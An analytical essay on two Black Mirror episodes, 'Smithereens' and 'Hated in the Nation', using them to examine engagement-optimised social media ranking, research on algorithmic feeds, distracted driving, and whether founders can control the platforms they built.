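# Black Mirror's "Smithereens" and "Hated in the Nation": creators who lose control of what they built

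## The two episodes and where they came from

"Hated in the Nation" (2016) and "Smithereens" (2019) are episodes of *Black Mirror*, a British anthology series about people and technology. Series creator Charlie Brooker wrote both, and James Hawes directed both. In each episode, people have built a system that many others use or depend on, and they cannot stop it when it does harm. The system in "Smithereens" is a social network designed to hold its users' attention. In "Hated in the Nation" it is a fleet of robot bees, which a saboteur turns into weapons and aims using a hashtag.

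Each episode of the series has its own characters and world. Channel 4 broadcast the first episodes in Britain in 2011, and Netflix took over from the third season. In *The One with Charlie Brooker*, a podcast interview about screenwriting, August (2019) asked Brooker how the idea for the series took shape. Brooker had pitched an update of *The Twilight Zone*, the American anthology of the 1960s, and realized only while making the first season that technology could play the role in his stories that the supernatural had played in the older show.

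Both episodes are police stories. "Hated in the Nation" runs for 89 minutes and closes the third season, which Netflix released on 21 October 2016. It is set in a near future where bees have died out. "Smithereens" runs for 70 minutes and is the second of three episodes in the fifth season, released on 5 June 2019. It is set in 2018, and Brooker kept futuristic technology out of it.

### "Smithereens"

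Chris Gillhaney (Andrew Scott) drives for a ride-hailing app in London and waits for passengers outside the offices of Smithereen, a social network that reviewers likened to Twitter. He has met Hayley Blackwood, whose daughter killed herself, in group therapy. Hayley keeps trying to guess the password to her daughter's account on Persona, a network resembling Facebook.

A Smithereen employee, Jaden Tommins (Damson Idris), gets into the car, and Chris abducts him at gunpoint. Chris wants to talk to Billy Bauer (Topher Grace), the company's founder and chief executive, and is furious to learn that Jaden is a new intern. A police officer spots Jaden in the back seat with a bag over his head and gives chase. Chris swerves to avoid two teenage cyclists and stalls in a field, where the police surround him.

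Chris sends a photograph of Jaden at gunpoint to Jaden's superior, and the news reaches Penelope Wu (Ruibo Qian), the chief operating officer, in the United States. While officers visit Chris's listed address, Smithereen's staff learn about his life from his social media profiles. He used to be a teacher, his fiancée Tamsin died three years earlier in a collision with a drunk driver, and he has planned the kidnapping for weeks. They also keep him on hold and, according to a Refinery29 (2019) recap, secretly listen in on the car while a "Stressbuster" playlist plays.

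Bauer is on a ten-day silent retreat in Furnace Valley, Utah, but has already given up on the silence when an assistant finds him. Chris threatens to shoot Jaden in five minutes unless Bauer calls. Wu and the FBI advise Bauer not to call, but he does.

Chris tells Bauer that the drunk driver took the blame for a crash Chris believes he caused himself. Bustle's *The 'Black Mirror' "Smithereens" Ending Is Ambiguous* says he had glanced down at a notification that someone liked his comment on a dog photo. Bauer replies by confessing that the company has grown beyond his control. Chris cuts him off, saying he came only to be heard and now means to kill himself. Bauer begs to be allowed to help, and Chris thinks of one favour, asking him to get Persona to give Hayley her daughter's password.

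Chris then tries to let Jaden go, but Jaden will not leave him to die and fights him for the gun. Police marksmen fire into the car on the orders of the officer in charge. Brooker never reveals who they hit. Den of Geek's explainer of the ending, *Black Mirror*, pointed out that the last shot sounds as Hayley presses Enter on the password. Viewers do not learn what she finds either. People around the world glance at the news on their phones and carry on with their day. Bauer looks distraught for a moment, then closes his eyes and goes back to meditating.

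### "Hated in the Nation"

Detective Chief Inspector Karin Parke (Kelly Macdonald) tells this story to a public inquiry. It starts with Jo Powers, a newspaper columnist who dies at home of a cut throat on a day when people online are abusing her for an article. Her husband, who is in hospital, insists that she cut her own throat with a wine bottle. Parke and a trainee detective, Blue Coulson (Faye Marsay), question a primary school teacher who had sent Powers an insulting cake. The teacher had also posted Powers's name with the hashtag #DeathTo and thought it was a harmless game.

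The autopsy reveals a robot bee in the pain centre of Powers's brain; she had probably cut her own throat to stop the pain. The bee is an Autonomous Drone Insect (ADI). The company Granular makes ADIs, and the government has deployed them to replace the extinct bees. Rasmus Sjoberg (Jonas Karlsson), who leads the project at Granular, recognises the drone as one of his but fails to trace whoever hijacked it.

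The next victim is a rapper, Tusk, who has insulted a young fan on television. He has a seizure, doctors put him in an MRI scanner, and the magnet drags an ADI out of his brain through the eye socket. Shaun Li (Benedict Wong), an agent of the National Crime Agency, joins the case. Coulson finds that automated accounts started the hashtag by posting a video explaining the "Game of Consequences", in which the person named most often with #DeathTo each day will die.

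By then Clara Meades is at the top of the list, hated for a disrespectful photograph at a war memorial. The detectives take her to a safe house. Sjoberg, watching for intrusions, loses control of every ADI in the system, and the drones surround the building. One gets in through an extractor fan and kills her. Coulson works out that the drones find their victims by facial recognition, and Sjoberg admits they can do this because the government had made its funding conditional on using them for mass surveillance. The public now knows that the hashtag is getting people killed, but people keep posting it, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer moves to the top of the list.

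Interviews with Granular's staff lead the police to Garrett Scholes (Duncan Pow), a former employee who worked on the ADI system. He had once saved his colleague and flatmate, Tess Wallander, when she attempted suicide after a wave of online hatred. Coulson finds Scholes's manifesto in the memory of the drone that killed Powers. The police use a location tag in a selfie to find his hideout, where they seize a hard drive containing his hacking tools.

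The drive is a trap. It unlocks a file of identification numbers for the phones of everyone who has used #DeathTo. Parke concludes that these people were Scholes's real targets and that he wants the police to act on what they have found. Li overrules her and forces the shutdown. The drones shut down, then reactivate and kill 387,036 people. The dead include Nick Shelton, an officer on Parke's team, who had posted the hashtag with Scholes's name to provoke him. Parke indicates to the inquiry that Coulson has apparently killed herself. Afterwards she receives a text from Coulson, who has followed Scholes abroad and found him.

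### What Brooker and Jones say inspired the stories

Brooker makes *Black Mirror* with the producer Annabel Jones, and the two gave several interviews when "Smithereens" came out. In Den of Geek's *Black Mirror season 5*, Brooker said the whole episode began with Hayley. He wanted to write about a mother trying to get into her dead daughter's account, and to set the story in the present. He came up with the phone that causes the crash "pretty much last". He had read about people who answered a phone just before something terrible happened, and about playground accidents rising again because parents were looking at their screens. He and Jones left what Hayley discovers unexplained because a neat reason for a suicide would have been glib.

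Shepherd (2019), in *Charlie Brooker interview*, got a slightly different list of origins. One was again grief, in an age when a dead person's life stays on social media. The other was a ride in an Uber. Brooker had been absorbed in his phone, looked up in a place he did not recognise, and saw that the driver had stopped and was rummaging in the boot for what turned out to be a bottle of water. Jones had a similar story, in which a mistyped postcode led to the wrong part of the city, and she was interested in how readily a passenger trusts a stranger. The two lists are broadly compatible, and neither gives the idea that has come to define the episode, a product built to be hard to put down, as its starting point.

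Bauer's retreat also has a source. Brooker told Gorton (2019), in *Charlie Brooker*, that he had seen a tweet by Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, about coming back from a silent retreat. He said the replies immediately filled with complaints that Twitter was hell and that Nazis were running around on it. Brooker saw a parallel with Chris, who also meditates and also cannot keep his mind where he wants it. He dated the tweet to 2016, but Gorton corrected the year to 2018 and added that Dorsey had gone on the retreat to "hack the deepest layer of the mind and reprogram it".

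The year is right, but the quotation belongs to a different retreat. Dorsey tweeted about two of them in 2018:

- The first ran over Christmas 2017. Dorsey went quiet on 21 December and returned on New Year's Day to announce ten days of silent meditation ("Wow, what a reset!"), according to Business Insider India's *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey tried the meditation craze* (2018). VICE called the tweet tone-deaf, coming from a man whose platform let abusive and violent language thrive.
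- The second began on the night of his birthday, 19 November 2018, in Myanmar. The Statesman printed the tweet of 9 December that opened his account of it, and Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, traced the line about hacking the mind to the same thread. The anger this time was about Myanmar's persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom Dorsey had not mentioned. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported him defending himself three days later.

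The December thread came too late to have inspired "Smithereens". KentOnline's *Filmed in Kent* (2018) reported on 24 November that *Black Mirror* had filmed in the village of Cobham in June, and on the day of release KentOnline confirmed that the Cobham field was a location for "Smithereens". Grace shot his own scenes separately, in Spain, so the June date doesn't establish when those were filmed. But Brooker told August that the script already existed when the crew was working on *Bandersnatch*, an interactive film that Netflix released that same December. The New Year tweet is the remaining candidate, and the replies Brooker remembers match the complaints about it.

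The correction somewhat affects how to read Bauer. In January 2018, Dorsey's critics accused him of neglect for being away meditating while his platform was in trouble. Brooker was kinder to Bauer, describing him to Gorton as a man "struggling to be at the helm" of a creation that had become something he did not foresee. The retreat in the finished episode can be read as a sign of either neglect or helplessness.

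"Hated in the Nation" grew from a cruder premise, in which characters vote for a person and a robot kills the winner. Brooker developed it from his own experience. In 2004 he ended a column in *The Guardian* with a joke wishing that someone would assassinate President George W. Bush. The paper apologised and took the column down, and Brooker received what he called "blood-curdling messages" threatening him. He described this on the radio programme *Fresh Air*, in an interview that KASU (2016) carried, and connected it to a character's remark in the episode that being hated online feels like a change in the weather. He added that his own experience came before Twitter existed.

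Brooker also drew on Jon Ronson's book *So You've Been Publicly Shamed* (2015), about people whose lives fell apart after a crowd turned on them online, and on the hate mail that the comedian Stewart Lee received over *Jerry Springer: The Opera*. He modelled the form on Scandinavian crime series such as *The Killing*. He found the script hard to write and put it aside half finished. When he came back to it, he added the public inquiry so that Parke could explain things quickly.

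He modelled Scholes on two real killers, Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber" who sent bombs through the post, and Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Both men wrote manifestos, as Scholes does. Like their attacks, the massacre in "Hated in the Nation" is deliberate. Scholes carries it out by taking command of drones whose builders meant no harm.

Brooker does not describe his stories as warnings. He told Shepherd that technological progress is inevitable and that he and Jones think more about the characters.

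### Who built what, and three ways to lose control of it

Bauer is the only platform founder in either story. Wu runs the company with him, but nothing suggests that she invented its product. Sjoberg is a different kind of creator. He leads a government-funded engineering project inside a firm and has no part in the social network or the hashtag. Scholes helped build the ADI system and later devised the Game of Consequences, but he is not one of the creators who lose control, because his plan works.

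No founder, engineer or spokesman for the network that carries #DeathTo appears as a character, so nobody answers for the feed used to choose the victims, though the detectives can ask Sjoberg how his drones came to kill.

*Engagement* means the countable things users do on a platform, such as opening it, scrolling, liking, replying, sharing and staying on it. The like on Chris's comment was engagement, and the notification about it encouraged more.

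*Loss of steering* means that a system still works as designed, but its maker no longer sets its goals. Bauer says this has happened to Smithereen. *Seizure* means that someone else takes command of the system, as Scholes does with the drones (ADIs) in "Hated in the Nation". *Lock-in* means that too much depends on the system for anyone to switch it off without intolerable harm. The ADIs are also an example of this, since a country without bees needs them for pollination.

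In "Hated in the Nation," viewers see Sjoberg at his controls as the drones are seized and stop responding to him. In "Smithereens," they have only what Bauer tells an armed man over the phone as evidence that he can no longer steer what he built.

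## How engagement optimisation works, in Smithereen and in real platforms

In his brief confession, Bauer makes five claims about how Smithereen became something he regrets. Companies and outside researchers have published enough about real platforms for readers to check most of these claims.

Bauer begins his speech with the company's modest origins. "It wasn't supposed to be like this," he says in Rice Media's transcription. Kleinman quoted more of the speech in *'Black Mirror' Season 5, Episode 2 “Smithereens” Says What Zuckerberg Won't* and wrote that Bauer describes humbler original goals. Viewers never see the early company, so his account is all they have.

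Bauer then faced pressure to improve the numbers: "Gotta keep optimizing. Gotta keep people engaged." He doesn't explain why he had to. In *People as Commodity*, the social psychologist Guadagno gave the usual commercial reason, which is that time and attention on a platform yield data about users' beliefs and behaviour that companies use to target advertisements. Bauer is describing *engagement optimisation*, which means repeatedly changing a product, and choosing what each user sees, to raise measured engagement.

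Bauer compares the result to a crack pipe and to "some kind of Vegas casino where we sealed off all the fucking doors". The closest real equivalent is probably the feed that loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, so there is no last page to stop at. But users can still quit, even in the episode. Guadagno points out that Chris stopped using Smithereen soon after the crash.

Bauer next describes a department where "all they do is tweak it like that on purpose". This is the most accurate part of the speech, provided that "on purpose" refers to the engagement and not to the harm. Nobody in such a department is trying to cause car crashes. His last claim about these people, "They've got dopamine targets", is the weakest of the five, for reasons explained after the mechanics. He also says he can do nothing to stop any of it, which could be false even if the rest of his description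 is right.

### The testing loop

The work of Bauer's department probably looks something like this:

1. The company picks a metric, meaning a number it can count every day, such as minutes of use per person or the share of users who come back tomorrow.
2. A team changes one thing and gives the new version to a random sample of users, while everyone else keeps the old one. Engineers call this an A/B test.
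3. If the metric is higher in the sample, the company gives the change to everybody.
4. The team starts again from the improved version.

Real platforms do work this way. Companies use A/B tests to find the feed rankings that best keep users coming back, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with an algorithmic feed than with a chronological one.

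If a team keeps fifty changes that each raise time on the app by 1%, the total rise is about 64%, because the gains compound (1.01 to the power of 50 is about 1.64). No single change made the app hard to put down, and a person who worked on only one of them can truthfully say that it did very little.

The loop can also produce a harm that nobody chose. Suppose a platform notifies people when someone replies to them, and a team tests adding notifications for likes on their comments. People in the test open the app more often, so the team releases the change to everyone. Suppose also that the extra notifications cause one additional fatal crash for every 100 million days of use. A two-week test on one million people covers 14 million days of use, so the expected number of additional fatal crashes is 0.14. Most likely there are none, and the team sees no sign of the harm. After the launch, with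 500 million people using the app daily, the extra notifications cause about five fatal crashes a day.

The metric counts minutes and visits, so if someone in the sample died, it would record only that one user had stopped opening the app. Chris's own case would have looked much the same, as an active user who went quiet. The department has no way to collect feedback about a death on an A-road. Chris seems to understand this when he tells Bauer, "Here's a bit of user feedback. Maybe factor that into your next update."

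Companies can measure more than engagement, and to some extent they do. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms ask users how interested they are in a post, predict their answers for other posts and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can improve retention. So a real engagement team may know more about what interests its users than Bauer's team seems to. But engagement still dominates ranking, and users answer surveys far less often than they click on posts, which makes their answers harder to predict.

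### How a feed scores a post

Testing changes to the product is half of engagement optimisation. The other half is choosing posts for each user, and this is the job of a *ranking algorithm*, the program that scores posts and decides their order in a feed. The usual formula is simple:

score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The actions are things a user might do with a post, such as liking, replying to or sharing it. A model trained on users' past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will take each action. The weights are numbers that represent how much the company wants each action, and people at the company can change them.

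Twitter published much of its code in 2023, which gave outsiders an unusually good look at how it weighted different kinds of engagement. Its model at the time predicted ten kinds, including replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics found the weights in a file released with the code. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then responded to was worth 75. Twitter soon revised the weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

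Take two posts and count only likes and replies. The probabilities here are made up, but the weights are Twitter's revised ones.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1175 |
| Hostile post | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425 |

The hostile post scores more than three and a half times as high, though fewer than half as many people would like it. It scores higher because it draws more replies, and a furious rebuttal adds as much to the score as a friendly answer. Someone could produce this result just by deciding, quite reasonably, that replies should count for more than likes, without writing any rule that favours hostility.

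Lowering the weight of a reply to 5 still leaves the hostile post first, with a score of 0.17 against 0.075 for the other post. The two posts tie when a reply is worth 1.2, less than two and a half likes, and the hostile post ranks first at any higher weight.

A real score has more terms than this, some of them negative. If one viewer in a thousand reported the hostile post and nobody reported the calm one, a report would need a weight of about −308 to cancel the hostile post's lead. Penalties have to be very large to matter because few people report anything.

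X, known as Twitter until July 2023, now publishes more about how it recommends posts. On 10 January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release the recommendation code and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on the changes. PPC Land (2026) reported the first release later that month. In an update dated 15 May, X (2026) added a version of the system that outsiders can run from end to end, and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) covered a further release in August.

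The basic formula is still in use. According to the description X published with the code, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post. The final score is a weighted combination of these predictions, in which a like still has a weight of 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, counts about sixty predictions, including the chances that the user will copy the link, follow the author, mute the author or report the post, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it.

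The published weights show which kinds of engagement X wants posts to get, but it is much harder to work out from the code which posts will get them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, commenting on the 2023 release, argued that the data matter much more than the code. Two different models trained on the same data will behave more alike than the same model trained on two different datasets, because the patterns in users' behaviour come from the data.

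Facebook had a version of this problem years earlier. In 2018, aiming to make the site better for people, it announced in a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together" that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reactions, over more passive use. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side were especially good at drawing comments and reactions. The "angry" reaction was the most popular in their data. They concluded that Facebook's change, meant to bring people together, may have favoured hostility towards the other side. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that Facebook had for a time given every emoji reaction, including anger, five times the weight of a like. It also reported that Facebook had cut the weight of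 the angry reaction to zero in 2020. This is a closer match for Bauer's story than anything at Twitter, because the people who chose the metric meant well.

### What engagement ranking does to feeds and to people

The worked example assumes that hostile posts draw more replies. To find out which posts a real ranking algorithm promotes, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and were not told which set each tweet came from.

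The algorithm selected angrier and more partisan tweets than the chronological feed did. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much tweets normally vary. Expressions of anger were 0.47 SD higher, and hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 SD higher. Readers also felt 0.27 SD angrier and somewhat worse about their political opponents, though they felt slightly happier too.

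For each tweet, participants said whether they wished to see others like it. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 SD, but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Economists would call clicks a revealed preference and the survey answers a stated preference, and the two differed on political tweets. This is decent evidence for the part of Bauer's complaint that doesn't depend on his casino comparison, which is that a platform can get better at predicting what people will do and still give them things they say they do not want.

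Ranking by stated preferences would be only a partial fix. When Milli and colleagues rearranged the same tweets by what users said they valued, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The test drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

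The link between hostility and engagement is less settled than the Facebook story suggests. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, ranking by engagement increases hostility mainly by showing people more political posts.

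That finding was a side result of an experiment on whether hostile posts change how people feel about each other. (*Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2025.) In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

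The day after the experiment ended, everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts for a week were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. But the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The study did not establish how long the effects last.

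For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It did not measurably change how they felt about the two parties.

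Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. An engineer who turned off the ranking would therefore not restore users or their feeds to how they were before.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, went further and tested alternative rankings. In a six-month experiment around the 2024 presidential election, they assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One raised posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same while also lowering insults and outrage. The others added posts that defied political stereotypes, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or news from reliable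 outlets. When the results were pooled, the five alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

The change in time spent is more relevant to Bauer. The new rankings cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes a day on X. A team optimising for engagement would have rejected them at Facebook and Reddit and adopted them at X. Piccardi and colleagues had found no significant change in engagement, though The Decoder reported that people with cleaner feeds spent a little less time on X and gave out fewer likes. So "gotta keep people engaged" does not always require a nastier feed, but a company that follows that rule will keep a kinder one only where it raises engagement. Both experiments used browser extensions,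 which can't change feeds in phone apps, and Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect on hostility if a platform made the change itself.

### Dopamine and the word "addiction"

X's model predicts clicks, replies and seconds of viewing, and none of the published weights relates to brain chemistry. Measuring dopamine in a living person takes a brain scanner or an electrode, and no platform monitors its users with either. If Smithereen has "dopamine targets", they must be targets for engagement.

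The name has a history in the industry, though. Kleinman compares Bauer to Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said in 2017 that the site gave people a small hit of dopamine whenever someone liked or commented on a photo. Chris looks at almost exactly this kind of notification. Kleinman also writes that scientific studies have confirmed that such apps trigger dopamine release. Even if they do, so do food and music. Dopamine cells in the brain respond strongly to rewards that are better than expected, and they come to respond to signals that a reward is coming, which could plausibly include a buzzing phone. But people learn about all rewards this way, and that does not by itself make something a drug.

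Psychologists have not settled whether heavy social media use is an addiction. Guadagno, writing about the episode, called smartphones and social media accounts highly addictive. The World Health Organization is more cautious. Its current classification of diseases includes disorders for gambling and video games, which it defines by loss of control, neglect of other activities and continuing despite harm. The classification has no separate diagnosis for social media use.

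People may also be too quick to call themselves addicted to social media. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed American Instagram users. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think much frequent use is habit, meaning people open the app automatically when something familiar prompts them.

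Chris's description fits either word. In dialogue that Goh (2020) transcribes in *Biomedia*, Chris says that Smithereen was the first thing he saw in the morning and the last thing he saw at night, and that Tamsin was the same. "I got bored every ten seconds back then," he adds. Goh, a legal scholar, suggests that a feed relieves boredom just long enough to make life away from the screen feel duller, which sends the user back for more. The idea is appealing, but Goh bases it on media theory and a close reading of the episode, and it would need testing on actual users. The plot doesn't depend on which word is right, because a person with an ordinary habit also looks down when the phone lights up.

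### The glance at the phone

The crash is the only concrete harm that anyone in "Smithereens" traces to the product's design. Chris was driving on a quiet, straight A-road, with Tamsin asleep beside him, when he glanced at a notification. Tamsin died two months later, and the man in the other car died too.

Even a brief glance at a phone can cause a crash. At 60 miles an hour, the usual limit on a single-carriageway A-road, a driver who looks down for two seconds travels about 54 metres without seeing the road. A notification may distract the driver even before they look at it. Stothart and colleagues (2015), in *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, found that people did worse on a task requiring sustained attention when their phones buzzed or rang, even if they never touched them.

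The best evidence on real crashes comes from cameras inside cars. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus et al., 2016) analysed 905 crashes from recordings of more than 3,500 American drivers. Using a hand-held phone multiplied the odds of a crash by about 3.6, compared with driving sober, alert and attentive. So Chris is right that a glance at his phone could have killed two people.

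But the other driver was drunk, and in the same study alcohol or drugs multiplied the odds of a crash by about 36. On those figures, he was much more dangerous than Chris. The official version of the crash, which Chris thinks let him off, may therefore be closer to the truth than Chris's own. If so, Chris is less to blame than he thinks, and so is Smithereen. The comparison is different across a whole population, because the drivers in the study used their phones far more often than they drove drunk.

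## Whether a founder like Billy Bauer could stop it

Whatever share of the blame for the crash belongs to Smithereen, Bauer tells Chris that he can do nothing to stop what he started. He could mean any of four things:

- The technology is beyond him. Nobody at Smithereen could now change the product enough to matter.
- The company will not let him. If he ordered a change, executives, directors or investors would block it or replace him.
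- Rivals would take the users. Smithereen could become easier to put down, but people would pick up something else.
- He will not bear the cost. He could make the change, but he would lose money, growth or his position, and he would rather not.

Bauer would lose control of Smithereen's aims only if the technology or the company prevented him from changing them. If the obstacle is competition or cost, he still sets those aims and has chosen not to change them.

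### What Bauer manages to do in the episode

Bauer's staff try to manage him. According to TV Insider's *‘Black Mirror’ Holds Viewers Hostage in ‘Smithereens’*, he follows the company's talking points on the call until Chris shouts at him to speak like a human being. He also describes himself as a front man. This is the best evidence in the episode that the company has sidelined its founder.

But he gets his way all evening. Rice Media describes how, when his subordinates try to stop him from calling Chris, he invokes "God-mode" on his computer and finds the number instantly. Bustle adds that he hangs up on an FBI agent to do it. Topher Grace, who plays him, joked to Awards Focus that Bauer's "whole thing is God Mode", including his clothes and the house on the cliff. The name has a real precedent in Uber's God View, a tool that showed staff customers' rides in real time. BuzzFeed News reported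 in 2014 that a manager had used it to track a journalist.

God mode lets Bauer look up one man's phone number, but that takes much less power than deciding what the engagement department works on. An engineer with an old administrator's account might be able to look up the number too. His staff's behaviour is better evidence of his authority, because they advise him and plead with him, but nobody locks him out or overrules him. He then gets Persona, a company he doesn't run, to hand over the password for Hayley. That took influence, though Persona gave up very little.

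Rice Media also quotes Bauer saying "I'm quitting Smithereen". He can presumably quit, but the engagement department would still be there after he left. No scene shows him ordering a change to the product and being refused, so viewers never see the limits of his authority.

The people who made the episode are kinder to Bauer than this evidence requires. In TheWrap's *‘Black Mirror’: How Topher Grace Traveled Into the Past for ‘Smithereens’*, Grace called the image Bauer has built "a runaway train". He was less sure about the crisis that sends Bauer to the desert, saying that "whether or not it's real, he believes it is". He also thought founders like Bauer understand publicity very well. He doubted how deep the crisis goes, but did not say Bauer could stop the harm.

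Annabel Jones described Chris to Gorton as overwhelmed and "an onlooker". Bauer talks about his own role at Smithereen in much the same way, but the word describes Chris, a driver with no connection to the company, better than it describes the chief executive.

### Changing the product

Real owners have changed their feeds quickly. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and took it private. The following February, his tweet about the Super Bowl drew far fewer views than President Biden's. The newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had engineers work on the problem overnight, and that they released code multiplying the reach of his tweets by 1,000. The next day, users found their feeds full of his tweets.

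That was a vain use of the power Bauer says he lacks, but Musk has also promised to use it on Bauer's problem. In January 2025 he wrote that X was pushing too much negativity, which increased the time people spent but not the time they were glad to have spent. He announced a change to the algorithm, so he at least thought he still controlled it. It is hard to say how much the change did, and the code X published in 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

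Twitter had made a more careful attempt under Jack Dorsey, involving the retweet button, which Chris Wetherell built in 2009 and came to regret. Before the button existed, people repeated a tweet by copying and pasting it, which gave them a moment to think. Wetherell had hoped the button would help people who were seldom heard reach a larger audience. In 2019, when he no longer had any say over it, he told BuzzFeed News that watching a mob use it to harass people had made him think of a four-year-old handed a loaded weapon.

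Under Dorsey, Twitter changed the retweet button in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, so that pressing it opened a box inviting the user to add a comment. Twitter reported that total sharing fell by 20%. But 45% of the added comments were a single word, so the change had not made people much more thoughtful, and the company restored the old button in December.

Facebook has also reduced the time people spend on it, a number that Bauer says has to keep going up. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos and making similar changes had cut that time by about 50 million hours a day. Leaked documents later suggested that the company was also worried about people posting and commenting less, so his motives may have been mixed.

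So founders can change such a system, but they have a harder time predicting what a change will do. Twitter tried to encourage reflection and got one-word comments, while Facebook's attempt to make conversation friendlier may have rewarded hostility. Some effects also outlast their cause, as Gauthier and colleagues found at X. Bauer may be right that he can't undo what Smithereen has done to its users, but he could still stop it from doing more.

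### Who can overrule a founder

Whether a company can stop its founder depends mostly on shareholder votes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has about 2.2 billion ordinary shares with one vote each and about 340 million special shares with ten. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns nearly all the special shares. Those shares carry 3.4 billion of the 5.6 billion votes, or about 61%, though they make up about 13% of all shares. Meta's recent proxy statements, the documents companies send shareholders before annual meetings, report a similar voting share for him.

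With a majority of the votes, Zuckerberg can elect the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but his votes alone can defeat these proposals. He has also shown that he can ignore investors for a long time. In 2022 Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $13 billion while the company's shares fell by nearly two-thirds. One investor published an open letter asking him to spend much less on the division. Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people that November but kept the project going.

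American corporate law slightly limits even a founder with a majority. The people who ran the classified advertising site Craigslist had little interest in making more money from it, and eBay, a minority shareholder, took them to court. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled that directors of a for-profit company cannot adopt a defence against a shareholder in order to avoid pursuing profit altogether. The site stayed as plain as ever after the ruling. A founder who cuts engagement can nearly always argue that the company will do better in the long run if users trust it, and judges rarely second-guess such decisions.

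Dorsey had no such protection, because he owned about 2% of Twitter and his shares carried one vote each. The board had removed him as chief executive in 2008, and he returned to the job in 2015. In early 2020 Elliott Management, an investment firm known for forcing changes at companies, bought a stake of about 4% and pushed to replace him. Its complaints included his second job running the payments company Square and his plan to spend several months in Africa.

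Dorsey kept his job under an agreement with Elliott that March. Twitter gave Elliott a board seat, set up a committee to review its leadership and announced a goal of increasing its daily users by at least 20% that year. This is a real example of investors pressing a founder for growth, which is roughly what Bauer seems to be complaining about.

Dorsey resigned in November 2021. A year later he wrote that he had given up on his principles for social media when the activist investor arrived, and had planned his exit then. He said a key weakness was the lack of shares with extra votes, like Zuckerberg's. He had already written that his greatest regret was that Twitter "became a company".

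If Bauer's position is like Dorsey's, he has a point. But the principles Dorsey gave up on were mainly about taking control of online speech away from companies and governments. Making Twitter less absorbing was a separate goal, and he had had years to work on it. In April 2019, ten months before Elliott's campaign became public, he told a TED audience that he probably wouldn't create the like button if he were starting again. Twitter kept the button, even though he was chief executive at the time.

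Dorsey's resignation from Twitter did not slow anything down either. Five months later, the board agreed to sell the company to Musk, a sale Dorsey enthusiastically supported. If Bauer quits, he will either choose who runs Smithereen next or let others choose.

*Black Mirror* doesn't reveal what share of the votes Bauer has. His description of himself as a front man would fit a founder with 2%, but it would be an evasion from one with 61%.

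### What came out in court in 2026

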